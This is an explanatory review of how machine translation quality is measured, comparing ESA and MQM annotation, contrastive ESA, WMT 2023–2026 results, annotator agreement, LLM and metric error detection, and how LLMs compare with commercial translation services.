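ESA looks weaker than MQM for counting errors. To check that annotators were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." ESA annotators scored the damaged version lower than the original in 86 per cent of cases, and MQM annotators did so in 78 per cent. But ESA annotators highlighted the damage itself in only 56 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for MQM annotators. Kocmi and colleagues consider this less important for ESA, because an annotator can lower the score without marking the error. That is true for ranking systems, but a researcher counting errors from the ESA marks would have missed nearly half of these obvious ones. Part of the gap may be due to the MQM annotators' more specialised training.

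WMT adopted ESA with professional annotators in 2024 (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). It kept ESA in 2025 but used MQM for two language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

### Contrastive ESA

An annotator who judges one translation at a time has to reread the source text for every system. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a version of ESA that shows several translations of one document side by side. The annotator reads the source, marks minor and major errors in each translation, and gives each one its own score. Because the scores are on an absolute scale, researchers can simply average them, which they can't do with a ranking of the translations on one screen.

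The new guidelines are also more specific. Scores move in steps of 5, and the scale has five descriptions, from "not acceptable" (0 to 20) to "very good" (85 to 100). Unlike the earlier ESA and MQM instructions, the new guidelines mention hallucinations by name. Annotators should highlight any unsupported extra text and mark it as major. If a translation is in the wrong language, they should highlight all of it, mark it as major and give it a score of 0.

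Zouhar and colleagues first tested these changes with a single translation on the screen. Annotators took longer than with ordinary ESA (167 seconds per segment instead of 151) but marked more errors (3.5 instead of 2.8), and two annotators' scores for the same translation were closer together. In the main experiment, a different group of professional translators judged Japanese translations of 97 English segments, produced by nine machine systems and one human. They saw one to four translations at a time.

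| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Errors marked per segment | Average gap between two annotators' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 1.9 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 1.5 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 1.6 | 19.0 |

They recommend showing three translations, which took 31 per cent less time than showing one and gave the smallest gap between annotators. The time per segment fell from 81 seconds to 43 for news but stayed at about 55 for screenshots of social media posts.

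Annotators who saw three translations also marked about a fifth fewer errors. This is surprising because one argument for the side-by-side layout is that noticing a mistake in one translation helps annotators find it in the others. Some of the time saved may have come from leaving errors unmarked, although annotators also spent less time on each error they marked. The drop should have little effect on a ranking if it is about the same for all systems, but error rates from sessions with three translations aren't comparable with those from sessions with one.

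Zouhar and colleagues found that the same translation scored, on average, about half a point lower on a 100-point scale when it appeared beside stronger translations. They assigned translations to screens at random, so no system should always appear beside strong ones. A translation's position on the screen made very little difference to its score.

### The WMT26 annotation data

For its competition, WMT (2026) used contrastive ESA, showing annotators three translations at once with the document as context. The organisers planned to annotate weaker systems less often as results came in.

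*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analysed the annotations that WMT released, in which 383 annotators marked 561,481 error spans in the output of 48 systems. They rated 49.1 per cent of the spans major and 50.9 per cent minor. Each span has a field for an error category, but the field is always empty.

Researchers can use the data to rank the systems or compare their numbers of major errors, but not to tell whether any system hallucinates. A span marked as major could be an invented sentence, a wrong number or "cough" in place of "fever". Annotators who followed the contrastive ESA guidelines must have recognised inventions in order to mark them as major, but nobody recorded which major errors were inventions.

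Some error types may be recoverable from the annotations. Annotators mark omissions with a separate tag, and the 2026 automatic error detection task, which is based on the same annotations, also has a field for them (WMT, 2026). A translation in the wrong language should have a single major error span covering all of it and a score of 0. A fully detached hallucination could look the same, but a language identification program could usually distinguish the two. It would be less reliable for closely related languages. For example, the program that Kanojia and colleagues used on their own translations mistook correct Indonesian for Malay.

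Invented content is harder to recover because someone who knows both languages has to reread the spans. Kocmi and colleagues defended the loss of categories in ESA by arguing that it is meant for evaluation, not diagnosis, and that others can classify the marked errors afterwards. At ten seconds per span, classifying the whole release would take about 1,560 hours. It is more realistic to classify about 2,400 random spans from one system, which would take seven hours and be enough to estimate any category's share to within two percentage points. The sample still wouldn't include errors that annotators noticed but didn't mark.

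Even without categories, the scores depend on how researchers average them. Kanojia and colleagues' own entry ranked thirteenth of 44 when they averaged over segments, but twentieth when they averaged within each document first. The ranks differ because annotators saw each spoken document as one segment, while the average software document had about 25. Spoken material, on which the entry did worst, made up a fifth of its segments but two-thirds of its documents. Machine translations corrected by people rose from eighth to second under the second method. The release doesn't specify which average is official.

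To compute a score from the spans alone, a researcher must also choose a formula. For its automatic error detection task, WMT starts from 100 and subtracts 10 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, with a minimum of 0. Under this rule, systems A and B in the school-trip example would both score 96.25. Human annotators would probably give lower scores, since the contrastive ESA guidelines suggest 45 to 60 for a translation with noticeable omissions, and "She rang his parents" might fall in that range.

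### Designing a small study

A researcher comparing two systems on a few hundred pages can't match WMT's scale but can copy most of its precautions. The researcher first has to decide whether annotators should categorize errors. ESA, which doesn't use categories, is cheaper and suits a study that only aims to find the better system. Finding out what kinds of errors the systems make requires categories, including separate ones for invented content and wrong-language output, which MQM lacks.

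Annotators shouldn't know which system produced which translation, and each should see the translations in a different random order. Hiding the system is difficult with LLMs, because a note about word choice at the end of a translation reveals what kind of system wrote it. Researchers should decide in advance whether such notes count as errors, and record them either way.

Annotators should be professional translators who work from the source text. In WMT's original 2020 evaluation of Chinese-to-English translation, crowd workers compared each translation with a reference translation and never used the Chinese text. In the data that Freitag and colleagues later re-examined, these workers ranked a professional human translation below all eight machine systems. The MQM annotators, who had the source and the whole document, ranked it above all eight.

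Freitag and colleagues also estimated that each system needs 951 ratings for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English for its MQM ranking to come close to the one from their full data. These figures assume three consecutive sentences from each document, which gave more accurate results than longer passages from fewer documents. All systems should translate the same sentences, and if possible the same annotator should judge every version of a sentence.

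Measuring rare errors also requires large samples. If a system hallucinates in 1 per cent of segments, a sample of 25 has a 78 per cent chance of containing no hallucinations. Thellmann and colleagues used 25 segments and one professional annotator for each of nine languages. This suited their aim of testing how well automatic tools reproduce human marks, but the sample would be far too small for comparing hallucination rates. At a rate of 0.2 per cent, a researcher needs about 1,500 segments for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one hallucination.

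Researchers should also report the prompt, the settings and the exact model version. If the company doesn't disclose the version, they should report the test date and whether they used the website or the API. Without these details, another team that gets a different result can't tell whether the model has changed or the annotators were stricter.

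## How reliable are the error counts?

Two professional translators who mark the errors in the same translation usually produce different lists. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) measured this disagreement and tested whether an LLM could replace one of the translators. Some of their data comes from WMT's 2023 competition, where three annotators independently marked English–German and Chinese–English translations using MQM.

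### How far annotators agree

Almaghout and her co-authors at Apple measured agreement with F1. For annotators A and B,

F1 = 2 × matching marks ÷ (marks by A + marks by B)

If two annotators each mark ten errors and five match, F1 is 0.5. In the loosest version, two marks match if they share at least one character. Stricter versions also require the same severity or the same category. The right-hand column gives the range for four LLMs, each compared with the human annotators.

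| What has to match | Two humans | LLM and human |
|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 0.51 | 0.39–0.44 |
| Overlap, both major | 0.45 | 0.31–0.43 |
| Overlap, both minor | 0.33 | 0.12–0.17 |
| Both mistranslation | 0.37 | 0.32–0.37 |
| Both omission | 0.36 | 0.06–0.30 |
| Both addition | 0.26 | 0.11–0.21 |
| Both non-translation | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Both untranslated text | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Segment has no errors | 0.10 | 0.00–0.15 |

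Only about half of one annotator's marks match any mark in the other's list. For additions, about a quarter match an addition in the other list. Agreement is even lower for non-translation and untranslated text, the categories closest to hallucination and wrong-language output. Both are rare, so a few segments could change these figures a lot, but the same is true of any count of hallucinations.

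The figure for error-free segments is low partly because many segments in this data are several sentences long. Annotators also often disagree about whether a small flaw counts as a minor error.

The results were similar for ESA. In WMT's 2025 data, F1 between two annotators was 0.45 for any overlap, 0.32 for major errors, 0.23 for minor errors and 0.20 for missing content. Popov and colleagues report a higher figure for English–Russian ESA, 59 per cent overlap between pairs of annotators, but they calculated it differently.

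The Apple team measured agreement on whole-segment scores with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The conventional minimum for drawing tentative conclusions is 0.667. Alpha was well below this for the MQM scores, and for the ESA scores in nearly every language pair, although Almaghout and colleagues doubt that the threshold is realistic for such a subjective task.

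English to Egyptian Arabic was an exception, with an alpha above 0.90. About 60 per cent of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, and under the guidelines annotators had to score such output 0. People can apparently count wrong-language output quite reliably when the guidelines cover it. The high alpha is weak evidence of how well the annotators agreed on anything else.

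### What a second pass finds

Low agreement can mean that annotators judge the same passage differently or that each of them overlooks errors. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, separated the two causes by giving professional annotators a finished set of error marks to correct. The annotators could delete, change or add marks, and they didn't know whether the first set was their own work, a colleague's or the output of an automatic system.

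The texts were news translations from the same 2023 competition, with 247 Chinese and 100 English source segments and up to 16 translations of each segment. The table shows what happened to every 100 original marks, with Chinese–English first and English–German second.

| Who made the first marks | Deleted | Changed | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same annotator | 11 / 10 | 8 / 6 | 81 / 83 | 30 / 41 |
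| Another annotator | 25 / 21 | 13 / 12 | 62 / 67 | 59 / 55 |
| An automatic system | 29 / 25 | 23 / 28 | 48 / 48 | 174 / 202 |

When annotators reviewed their own work, they kept most of the errors they had marked but also found many they had missed. Even after subtracting deletions, their lists grew by about 19 per cent for Chinese–English and 31 per cent for English–German. Lists that they reviewed for a colleague grew by about a third.

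Riley and colleagues tested whether the extra marks annotators make on a second pass are real errors by comparing two groups with no members in common. The groups' marks became more alike after the second pass, which should not happen if the extra marks were arbitrary. In one comparison, the F1 for marked characters rose from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese–English and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English–German. The groups also agreed more often on which of two translations was better. The gains were modest, and most of the disagreement remained after two passes.

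The researchers also planted false errors in one document per language pair, marking random words as major errors where none of the three original annotators had marked anything. Reviewers deleted 82 per cent of these in Chinese–English and 71 per cent in English–German, and left 13 and 25 per cent untouched, respectively. One English–German reviewer kept 79 per cent of them. A study that relies on one reviewer could therefore happen to choose someone who leaves most false errors in place.

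### Comparing systems that make few errors

Missed errors bias a comparison when one system's errors are harder to notice than the other's. If annotators overlook a quarter of the errors in both systems, the ratio between the two counts stays about the same, though the smaller counts make it less certain. But annotators are more likely to notice a clumsy literal translation like "pressed an eye shut" than an invented fine in a fluent sentence, so a single annotation pass may favor the more fluent system.

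False or debatable marks are a bigger problem when systems are good. Suppose system A has an error in 2 per cent of its segments and system B in 4 per cent. Annotators find all of these, but they also mark something debatable in 10 per cent of the correct segments from each system. The measured rates are then

A: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 11.8 per cent

B: 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10 = 13.6 per cent

B makes twice as many errors as A but appears only 15 per cent worse. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher with separate samples from each system would need about 1,100 segments per system without the debatable marks and about 5,400 with them.

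Minor errors make this worse because annotators agree on them least, and rankings depend on them more as systems improve. Counting only major errors removes many of the debatable marks but leaves fewer errors to count.

Popov and colleagues had three people annotate each segment with ESA, and the averaged scores varied less than those from a single annotator. But averaging can't recover an error that all three missed. A second annotation pass can catch such errors if it includes the segments where the first annotator marked nothing. Reviewers who see only marked segments will remove false alarms but find few of the missed errors, and missed errors were mainly what Riley and colleagues' reviewers found.

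### LLMs as error annotators

Researchers increasingly ask an LLM to mark the errors instead, which costs much less. Almaghout and colleagues gave a version of the human annotators' guidelines to four LLMs: Qwen3.5-397B, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. As the first table shows, their agreement with people was close to the human level for mistranslations and much lower for minor errors. None of the four ever matched a human on untranslated text or non-translation. At least 80 per cent of the character positions the models gave for errors didn't match the words they quoted, so the researchers had to search for the quoted words.

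The team also compared ESA scores across 44 combinations of language pair and type of text. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other in 8 combinations and significantly worse in 20. The other three models were better in 3 to 6 and worse in 23 to 32. An LLM may beat the human baseline because the human annotations are unreliable. On an internal test set, two rounds of human annotation for English–Hindi and English–Thai agreed with each other no better than chance. Gemini agreed much better with one round than with the other, which suggests that something went wrong in one of them.

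The LLMs' clearest scoring failure was on translations into Egyptian Arabic. The prompt required a score of 0 for any translation in the wrong language or variety, but the LLMs gave high scores to translations in Modern Standard Arabic, apparently because they were otherwise accurate.

Newer models may be better at marking translation errors. Thellmann and colleagues compared five automatic annotators with professional translators on 225 test questions that DeepL had translated from English into nine languages. They counted two error marks as a match if the overlap covered at least 80 per cent of the shorter one.

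| Annotator | F1 against the human marks |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.55 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.28 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 |
| LLaMA-4 | 0.13 |

GPT-5.2 did far better than the others, although its F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 depending on the language and it found only 44 per cent of the errors that the professionals had marked. It was the least likely to mark odd English in the source as a translation error. The study had only one professional per language, so it can't show whether a second would have agreed with the first more often than GPT-5.2 did. An F1 of 0.55 can't be compared directly with the 0.51 between people in the 2023 data, because the texts and the matching rules were different.

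Thellmann and colleagues also had LLMs answer the translated questions. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 percentage points lower on questions with a marked translation error, after allowing for whether the model could answer the English original. This held across the automatic annotators, so even an annotator that finds a small share of the errors can pick out translations that lower accuracy.

These figures concern where the errors are, and classifying errors is harder. In *RUBRIC-MQM*, Kim (2025) tested GPT-4o with GEMBA-MQM, a widely used prompt for marking errors. The passages with errors were highlighted in advance, so the model only had to choose a category and a severity. In a set of 1,000 Chinese–English segments with ten categories in equal numbers, GPT-4o labelled 43 per cent of the errors as mistranslations and chose the right category 28 per cent of the time. It labelled 64 per cent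 of the errors as major, although only half were.

In another set, about half of the highlighted passages were correct. GPT-4o never recognised that a passage was correct, partly because the prompt didn't offer "no error" as an option. Kim tried nine other prompts, the best of which identified 16 per cent of the correct passages. The highest category accuracy any of the nine reached on the balanced set was 30 per cent.

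An LLM judge with this bias would make two systems look more alike than they are. If one system mostly omits content and the other mostly mistranslates, the judge will label many of the omissions as mistranslations. Kim tested only models from 2024 and earlier, on one language pair, so the bias could be much larger or smaller in current models.

Other results are more favourable to LLM judges. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) found that open LLMs with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with human scores on system rankings more closely than human annotators agreed with each other. *Beyond Prompts* (October 2026) describes a family of LLM evaluators whose best version detects error spans as well as human experts, for about a twentieth of the price.

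The first result is compatible with poor error marking because a system's average combines hundreds of segments, and random mistakes in the marks largely cancel out. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (2025) reports the same split. Large LLMs did well at scoring whole systems, but detecting individual errors remained difficult. Almaghout and colleagues report that the best automatic entries scored 9 to 13 per cent on character-level F1, against 47 per cent for people. The second result is harder to reconcile with poor error marking, and suggests that the design of the evaluator matters a great deal. Neither result settles whether a judge shares the blind spots of the systems it evaluates, and averaging doesn't remove those, as the Egyptian Arabic scores show.

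People can also correct an LLM's error marks. Riley and colleagues' reviewers kept fewer than half of the automatic marks unchanged and added about two new ones for every original, because people had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. Even so, the reviewers' annotations were closer to the twice-checked human ones when they started from automatic marks than when they started from scratch. Starting from automatic marks also took 12 per cent less time for Chinese–English and 2 per cent less for English–German. The automatic marks came from GPT-4 and a tuned version of Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now old.

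### What automatic metrics miss

Most automatic scores come from a cheaper tool, the neural metric, which is a network trained on human quality scores to predict the score of a new translation. Reference-based metrics compare the translation with a human one, while reference-free metrics, also called quality estimation metrics, use only the source and the translation.

Some reference-free metrics don't take the requested language as an input, so they can rate an accurate Russian translation highly even if the user asked for Kazakh. Kanojia and colleagues had this problem while building machine-translated references for WMT's 2026 test. They used seven models with various prompts to generate up to 26 candidate translations of each of 3,277 documents, and scored the candidates with three reference-free metrics. For each document, they first chose the candidate with the best combined rank on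 two of the metrics, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL.

A language identification program flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents as being in the wrong language. Kanojia and colleagues attribute nine of these to the program, which mistook Indonesian for Malay, leaving 145. Most of the rest came from three target languages, each with 198 documents:

| Requested language | Flagged as wrong | Language of the chosen text |
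|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 63 | 50 Ukrainian, 13 Russian |
| Kazakh | 54 | 51 Russian |
| Armenian | 14 | 13 Russian |

For one of the Kazakh documents, a transcript of film dialogue, a fluent Russian version scored best on all three metrics. On MetricX, where 0 is perfect and 25 is worst, it scored 1.65, while the Kazakh version the researchers eventually used scored 2.58.

These figures measure how often the metrics selected a translation in the wrong language when given several candidates, not how often a model produces one. A single Russian candidate among 26 was enough for this to happen. Comparing the candidates with each other reduced the problem but still left 87 flagged documents, because several models had switched to the same wrong language and their outputs appeared to confirm one another. A penalty based on the language identification program reduced the number to zero, though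 it also penalised some correct Indonesian.

Metrics can also miss wrong names. *REBEAL* (2026) tested this by swapping names in the human reference, so that a correct translation no longer matched it. The scores barely changed, however many names were swapped. Stable scores could be reasonable when the source shows the right name, but spelling noise in the reference changed the scores much more. If a system writes "Ms Schmidt" for "Ms Keller", its score may hardly drop.

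In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, metrics agreed with human judges in most cases, but they favoured literal translations and were too lenient when crucial information was missing or wrong. *HydraQE* (2026), which presents a metric for speech translation, reports that metrics also struggle to detect fluent text unrelated to the source. This is probably partly because their training data consists mostly of good translations and contains few such hallucinations. HydraQE's developers generated artificial examples to fill the gap.

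It is less clear whether metrics penalise omissions and additions equally. Maksim Silchenko's QEbreak, listed on the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, is an audit of this question with a preregistered analysis plan.

Some metrics also mark errors, but their marks are a poor substitute for human ones. On translations that people had rated as good or nearly perfect, Kanojia and colleagues found that xCOMET-XL marked 6.77 errors per paragraph, while a human annotator marked 0.72. In paragraphs with at least one human mark, only about a fifth of xCOMET's marks overlapped a human mark, and it missed more than half of the human marks. For English–Chinese, it made about 42 marks for every human one.

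### Averaging over segments or documents

Even with perfect marks, the result depends on what the researcher averages over. Spoken material is the reason that Kanojia and colleagues' entry in WMT's 2026 competition ranked 13th by segment but 20th by document. The entry scored 63.2 out of 100 on this material, which was 19.8 per cent of its segments but 66.1 per cent of its documents, and much higher on everything else. The two averages are approximately

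by segment: 0.198 × 63.2 + 0.802 × 78.9 = 75.8

by document: 0.661 × 63.2 + 0.339 × 75.6 = 67.4

When the researchers resampled the segments, the entry ranked between 11th and 15th in 95 per cent of cases, so the choice of average moved it further than chance in the choice of segments would. The choice of average also affected whether the entry was significantly worse than machine translations that people had corrected. Outside spoken material, it scored 2.2 points lower when the researchers averaged over segments, a statistically significant gap. When they averaged over documents, the gap was 1.0 point and could have been due to chance.

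Error rates are even more sensitive to how they are averaged. Suppose a test has ten one-segment transcripts and ten software documents of 25 segments each, and a system invents text in two of the transcripts. Its hallucination rate is 0.8 per cent if the researcher pools all 260 segments, and 10 per cent if the researcher calculates a rate for each document and averages those. Both figures are correct, but the first describes the average segment and the second the average document.

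Measures of agreement also depend on how they are calculated. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026), ten professional English–Korean translators scored translations with ESA in three set-ups. The document-level set-up had the highest agreement when it was calculated per document and the lowest when it was calculated per segment.

Averaging automatic scores over languages can also mislead. Liu, Qu and colleagues warn in *XQ-MEval* that a metric may give translations of equal quality different scores in different languages, so a system could gain or lose points just because a test contains more of one language. Reporting results separately for each language pair and type of text avoids most of these problems, but each figure is then based on fewer segments.

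## Do language models make fewer errors than commercial systems?

The best LLMs probably make fewer errors than commercial systems, at least on whole documents in the languages that WMT tests. In 2024 and 2025, a general LLM won more language pairs than any other system in WMT's human evaluation. In 2026, the strongest machine entries were LLMs or systems built on them.

The evidence is less clear for sentences translated separately. In one study from the 2026 conference of the European Association for Machine Translation (EAMT), DeepL and Baidu's translation service scored higher than GPT-5.2. In another from the same conference, professional translators marked slightly more errors in an LLM's translations than in Google Translate's.

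WMT ranks systems by quality scores, not error counts. A higher ESA score implies fewer or milder errors, but it doesn't show their number or type.

### What a winning cluster is

WMT's organisers sort the systems by average human score. A small lead can come from chance in the choice of texts and annotators, so the organisers also test the differences for statistical significance. They draw a line wherever every system above it is significantly better than every system below it. The systems above the top line form the winning cluster, and the organisers treat them as tied.

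Suppose four systems average 90, 89, 87 and 80, and only gaps of 3 points or more are significant. No line can go under the first system, because 90 is not significantly better than 89, or under the second, because 89 is not significantly better than 87. The top line therefore falls between 87 and 80, and the first three systems all count as winners, even though the first is significantly better than the third.

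Several systems can therefore share a "win" in WMT's reports, and a win doesn't show how far ahead the winners were. Cluster size also depends on the annotation method. In 2024, ESA separated the systems into 37 per cent more clusters than an earlier scoring method, with half as many annotations.

### WMT from 2023 to 2025

The organisers subtitled their 2023 findings "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet". Three other evaluations from that year fit this verdict. According to Balashov, VanHorn and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Analytics for Freelancers II*, they suggested that the best LLMs could compete with dedicated NMT systems in languages with plentiful training text, but still had gaps in low-resource languages and specialised subjects. Those models are now several generations old.

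By 2024 the subtitle had become "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". Kocmi and colleagues evaluated entries from 28 participants in 11 language pairs, and translations they collected from eight LLMs and four online providers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet won nine pairs, more than any other system. Unbabel-Tower70B, an LLM that the translation company Unbabel had tuned for the task, won eight, the most of any participant. Most participants used an LLM in their systems. The best English-to-Spanish translations were nearly flawless, so the evaluation could hardly distinguish the strongest systems in that pair.

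Kocmi and colleagues made the 2025 test harder by selecting documents with a program that predicts, from the source text alone, how well systems will translate it. They kept the documents with the lowest predicted translation quality and removed garbled ones by hand. Their English news came from opinion pieces, which tend to have a more complex style than ordinary reports. The speech came from YouTube clips of 30 to 50 seconds, and participants received automatic transcripts along with the videos. Speech was the hardest to translate, as it had been in 2024, probably because of transcription errors. Fiction was the easiest, but the organisers had too little of it to select for difficulty.

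The organisers evaluated 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organisers added 24 LLMs and online services, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. People judged translations in half of the 30 language pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won 14 of those pairs.

Shy-hunyuan-MT, an entry from Tencent's Hunyuan family of models, came first by automatic scores in all but one language pair, but human judges placed it considerably below the best systems. It was still the best constrained system, winning ten pairs in that category.

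Something similar happened in 2024, when Unbabel-Tower70B led every automatic ranking but not every human one. The system used COMET, a neural metric, to choose among several candidate translations, and the organisers then ranked the systems with COMET. Before the 2025 human results came out, Kocmi and colleagues warned that the automatic ranking might again favour systems that choose translations this way. Training a model to raise its metric scores could have the same effect.

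Metrics are also poor at ranking good translations even when nobody has optimised for them. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took 398 source texts from the 2025 test and drew eight translations of each at random. They compared each metric's ranking with the human ranking, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The best metric scored 5.2 for English–Chinese and 8.6 for English–Russian. For Chinese, its top-ranked translation was also the one people scored highest 14 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. LLM judges that compared translations two at a time did better, scoring up to 23 for Chinese and 31 for Russian.

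In 2025, automatic scores determined which systems people would judge, so a commercial service that the metrics underrated may have no human ranking in some language pairs.

Dranch (2025) writes in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* that Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below LLMs on every task. Dranch co-authored the WMT findings but works for a translation company, and WMT identifies the online services only by letters. The claim is also hard to reconcile with ONLINE-B's high automatic score for Egyptian Arabic. It is worth following up, but it is not evidence of where each service finished.

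### Why human translations often missed the winning cluster

The organisers also enter a human translation of each text, called the reference. The reference was in the winning cluster in seven of 11 language pairs in 2024 but in only six of 15 in 2025.

One reason is that reference translations vary in quality, since sponsors pay for different language pairs and use different translation agencies. In 2024 Kocmi and colleagues had GPT-4 look for errors in the references before the human evaluation, and the Russian and Hindi ones did worst. The Russian agency improved its translations. The Hindi agency replied that its translations were flawless, but human judges later placed them in the third cluster.

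The competing systems have also improved. A reference translation drops out of the winning cluster when enough systems are significantly better than it, so stronger systems make this more likely. The 2025 test also added several new language pairs, so the two years aren't directly comparable. Balashov and colleagues report a similar pattern in preliminary results from their own human evaluation, in which experts judged a fair number of professional reference translations worse than the best machine output.

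A reference translation is made by particular translators under particular conditions, so a system that beats it hasn't necessarily surpassed the best human translation. In the 2026 results, a human translation came first.

### WMT26

The organisers titled their 2026 findings *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, according to the conference programme on Machine Translate. The title refers to the side-by-side annotation and to sampling weaker systems less.

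Kanojia and colleagues recomputed the results from the released annotations for 16 language pairs and 44 systems. Human translation from scratch had the highest average score, whether they averaged over segments or documents. Six participating systems scored higher than the human-corrected machine translations when averaged over segments.

They also compared their own entry with six of the strongest systems on the same segments. The gaps give approximate averages for each system over about 7,450 segments:

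| System | What it is | Average human score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General LLM | 82.7 |
| TRIVE | Translation agent that combines and checks translations | 82.6 |
| Wayfinder | Agent that combines several translations and checks the result | 82.6 |
| Lumen | Model trained to translate with instructions | 82.4 |
| UvA-MT | Two LLMs, with a third step to choose the best translation | 80.7 |
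| GPT-5.5 | General LLM | 80.2 |
| Kanojia and colleagues' entry | Selection from seven models | 75.9 |

The top four systems scored too close together to rank. Below them, adding steps to the translation process helped little. UvA-MT, the entry from Wu and colleagues in Amsterdam, had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each translate a document eight times, then used 142 pairwise comparisons to choose among the translations. It finished about half a point above GPT-5.5 and two points below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

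None of the six is a commercial translation service. Some well-known LLMs are also missing, perhaps only because nobody entered them. In March 2026, Kocmi announced on the conference's mailing list that the benchmarking of LLMs would focus on open-weight models (*WMT26 General MT shared task*, 2026).

The human lead looks small. Human translations exist for only six of the 16 language pairs, so their average comes from different texts than those of most systems. Comparing both with Kanojia and colleagues' entry is fairer. On the same segments, the entry trailed human translation from scratch by 5.7 points and corrected machine translation by 5.8, and in those six language pairs it trailed the six strong systems by about 5.3 points on average. The segments don't match exactly, but this suggests that the strongest systems are within about a point of the human versions.

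Annotators still marked fewer major errors in the human work than in the entry, with 0.30 per segment in translations written from scratch, 0.36 in corrected machine translations and 0.55 in the entry. Material with video or screenshots was hard for machines in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, averaged 74.7 on it and 88.6 on plain text.

The entry's result was weak mostly because Kanojia and colleagues chose among the seven models' translations largely by MetricX, a metric that on average rated TranslateGemma, Google's open translation model, above both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human judges gave documents an average score of 54.1 when the entry used TranslateGemma, 79.0 when it used GPT-5.5 and 80.9 when it used Gemini.

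Harder texts don't explain this gap, because Gemini's own submission scored about the same on the segments where the entry used a smaller open model (82.5) as on the rest (82.8).

### The medical sentences study

Balashov and colleagues wanted to know whether translators who handle confidential texts could use LLMs that run on their own computers. They compared nine such models with commercial services and GPT-5.2 on 1,143 English sentences, the first chapter of a guide to living with paralysis published by the Christopher & Dana Reeve Foundation. They sent each sentence to the LLMs separately and used the COMET-22 metric to compare the results with professional translations.

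| English to | Best commercial service | GPT-5.2 | Best local LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90.07 (DeepL) | 88.75 | 88.91 (Mistral Small 3.2) |
| Russian | 90.72 (DeepL) | 89.91 | 89.55 (TranslateGemma) |
| Japanese | 91.01 (DeepL) | 90.11 | 90.34 (TranslateGemma) |
| Chinese | 91.04 (Baidu) | 89.53 | 89.88 (TranslateGemma) |

The best commercial service beat GPT-5.2 in all four languages, by 0.8 to 1.5 points, and most differences between pairs of systems in the study were statistically significant. But one commercial service, DeepL, scored 89.31 for Chinese, slightly below GPT-5.2.

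### The post-editing study

*AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026) mainly studies AI post-editing, in which an LLM corrects an existing translation. Using human judges and real commercial work, it compares two versions of Welocalize's post-editing system with Google Translate, DeepL and an LLM that translated directly from the source. Nunziatini and Speroni both work for Welocalize, a translation company.

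Sixty professional translators assessed 6,618 English segments and their translations into ten languages, without knowing which system had produced each version. They marked errors and sorted the five versions into up to three ranks.

| System | Ranked best | Share of all errors | Share of major and critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, corrected by an LLM | 57% | 15.8% | 13.7% |
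| Mixed input, corrected by an LLM | 47% | 19.1% | 21.7% |
| Google Translate | 44% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| LLM translating directly | 41% | 21.1% | 19.7% |
| DeepL | 38% | 23.6% | 25.0% |

The mixed input combined machine translations with old human translations of similar sentences. The old translations made up 19 per cent of the segments in that set-up but accounted for 33 per cent of its severe errors.

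Every system translated the same segments, so the shares can be compared directly. The LLM and Google Translate were nearly equal, with the LLM making about 3 per cent more errors but 2 per cent fewer severe ones. The LLM made 11 per cent fewer errors than DeepL and 21 per cent fewer severe ones. The comparison with Google Translate also varied by subject. The LLM made fewer severe errors per segment in customer support texts (0.09 against 0.14) and slightly more in marketing texts (0.11 against 0.09).

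The LLM only drew with Google Translate despite having advantages. It received style guides and examples of approved translations, while Google Translate and DeepL received neither, and the judges could consult the clients' glossaries and style guides when these existed. But Nunziatini and Speroni tested only one LLM, which they don't name, so a stronger one might have done better.

Combining the two kinds of system worked best. When the LLM corrected Google Translate's output, the result had 23 per cent fewer errors than Google Translate alone and 25 per cent fewer than the LLM alone. Welocalize sells this kind of post-editing, so the finding needs independent confirmation, although the translators judged the versions blind.

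### Why the results differ

The medical study relies on COMET, whose ranking is open to doubt. For Japanese and Chinese, COMET scored TranslateGemma above GPT-5.2. At WMT26, MetricX similarly scored TranslateGemma above GPT-5.5, but human annotators rated GPT-5.5 much higher. DeepL's lead of about one point on COMET is therefore weak evidence that people would prefer its translations, though the metrics, model versions and texts were different, so this doesn't prove that COMET was wrong about DeepL. Balashov and colleagues found in their preliminary human results that COMET works well for ranking whole systems and much less well for single sentences.

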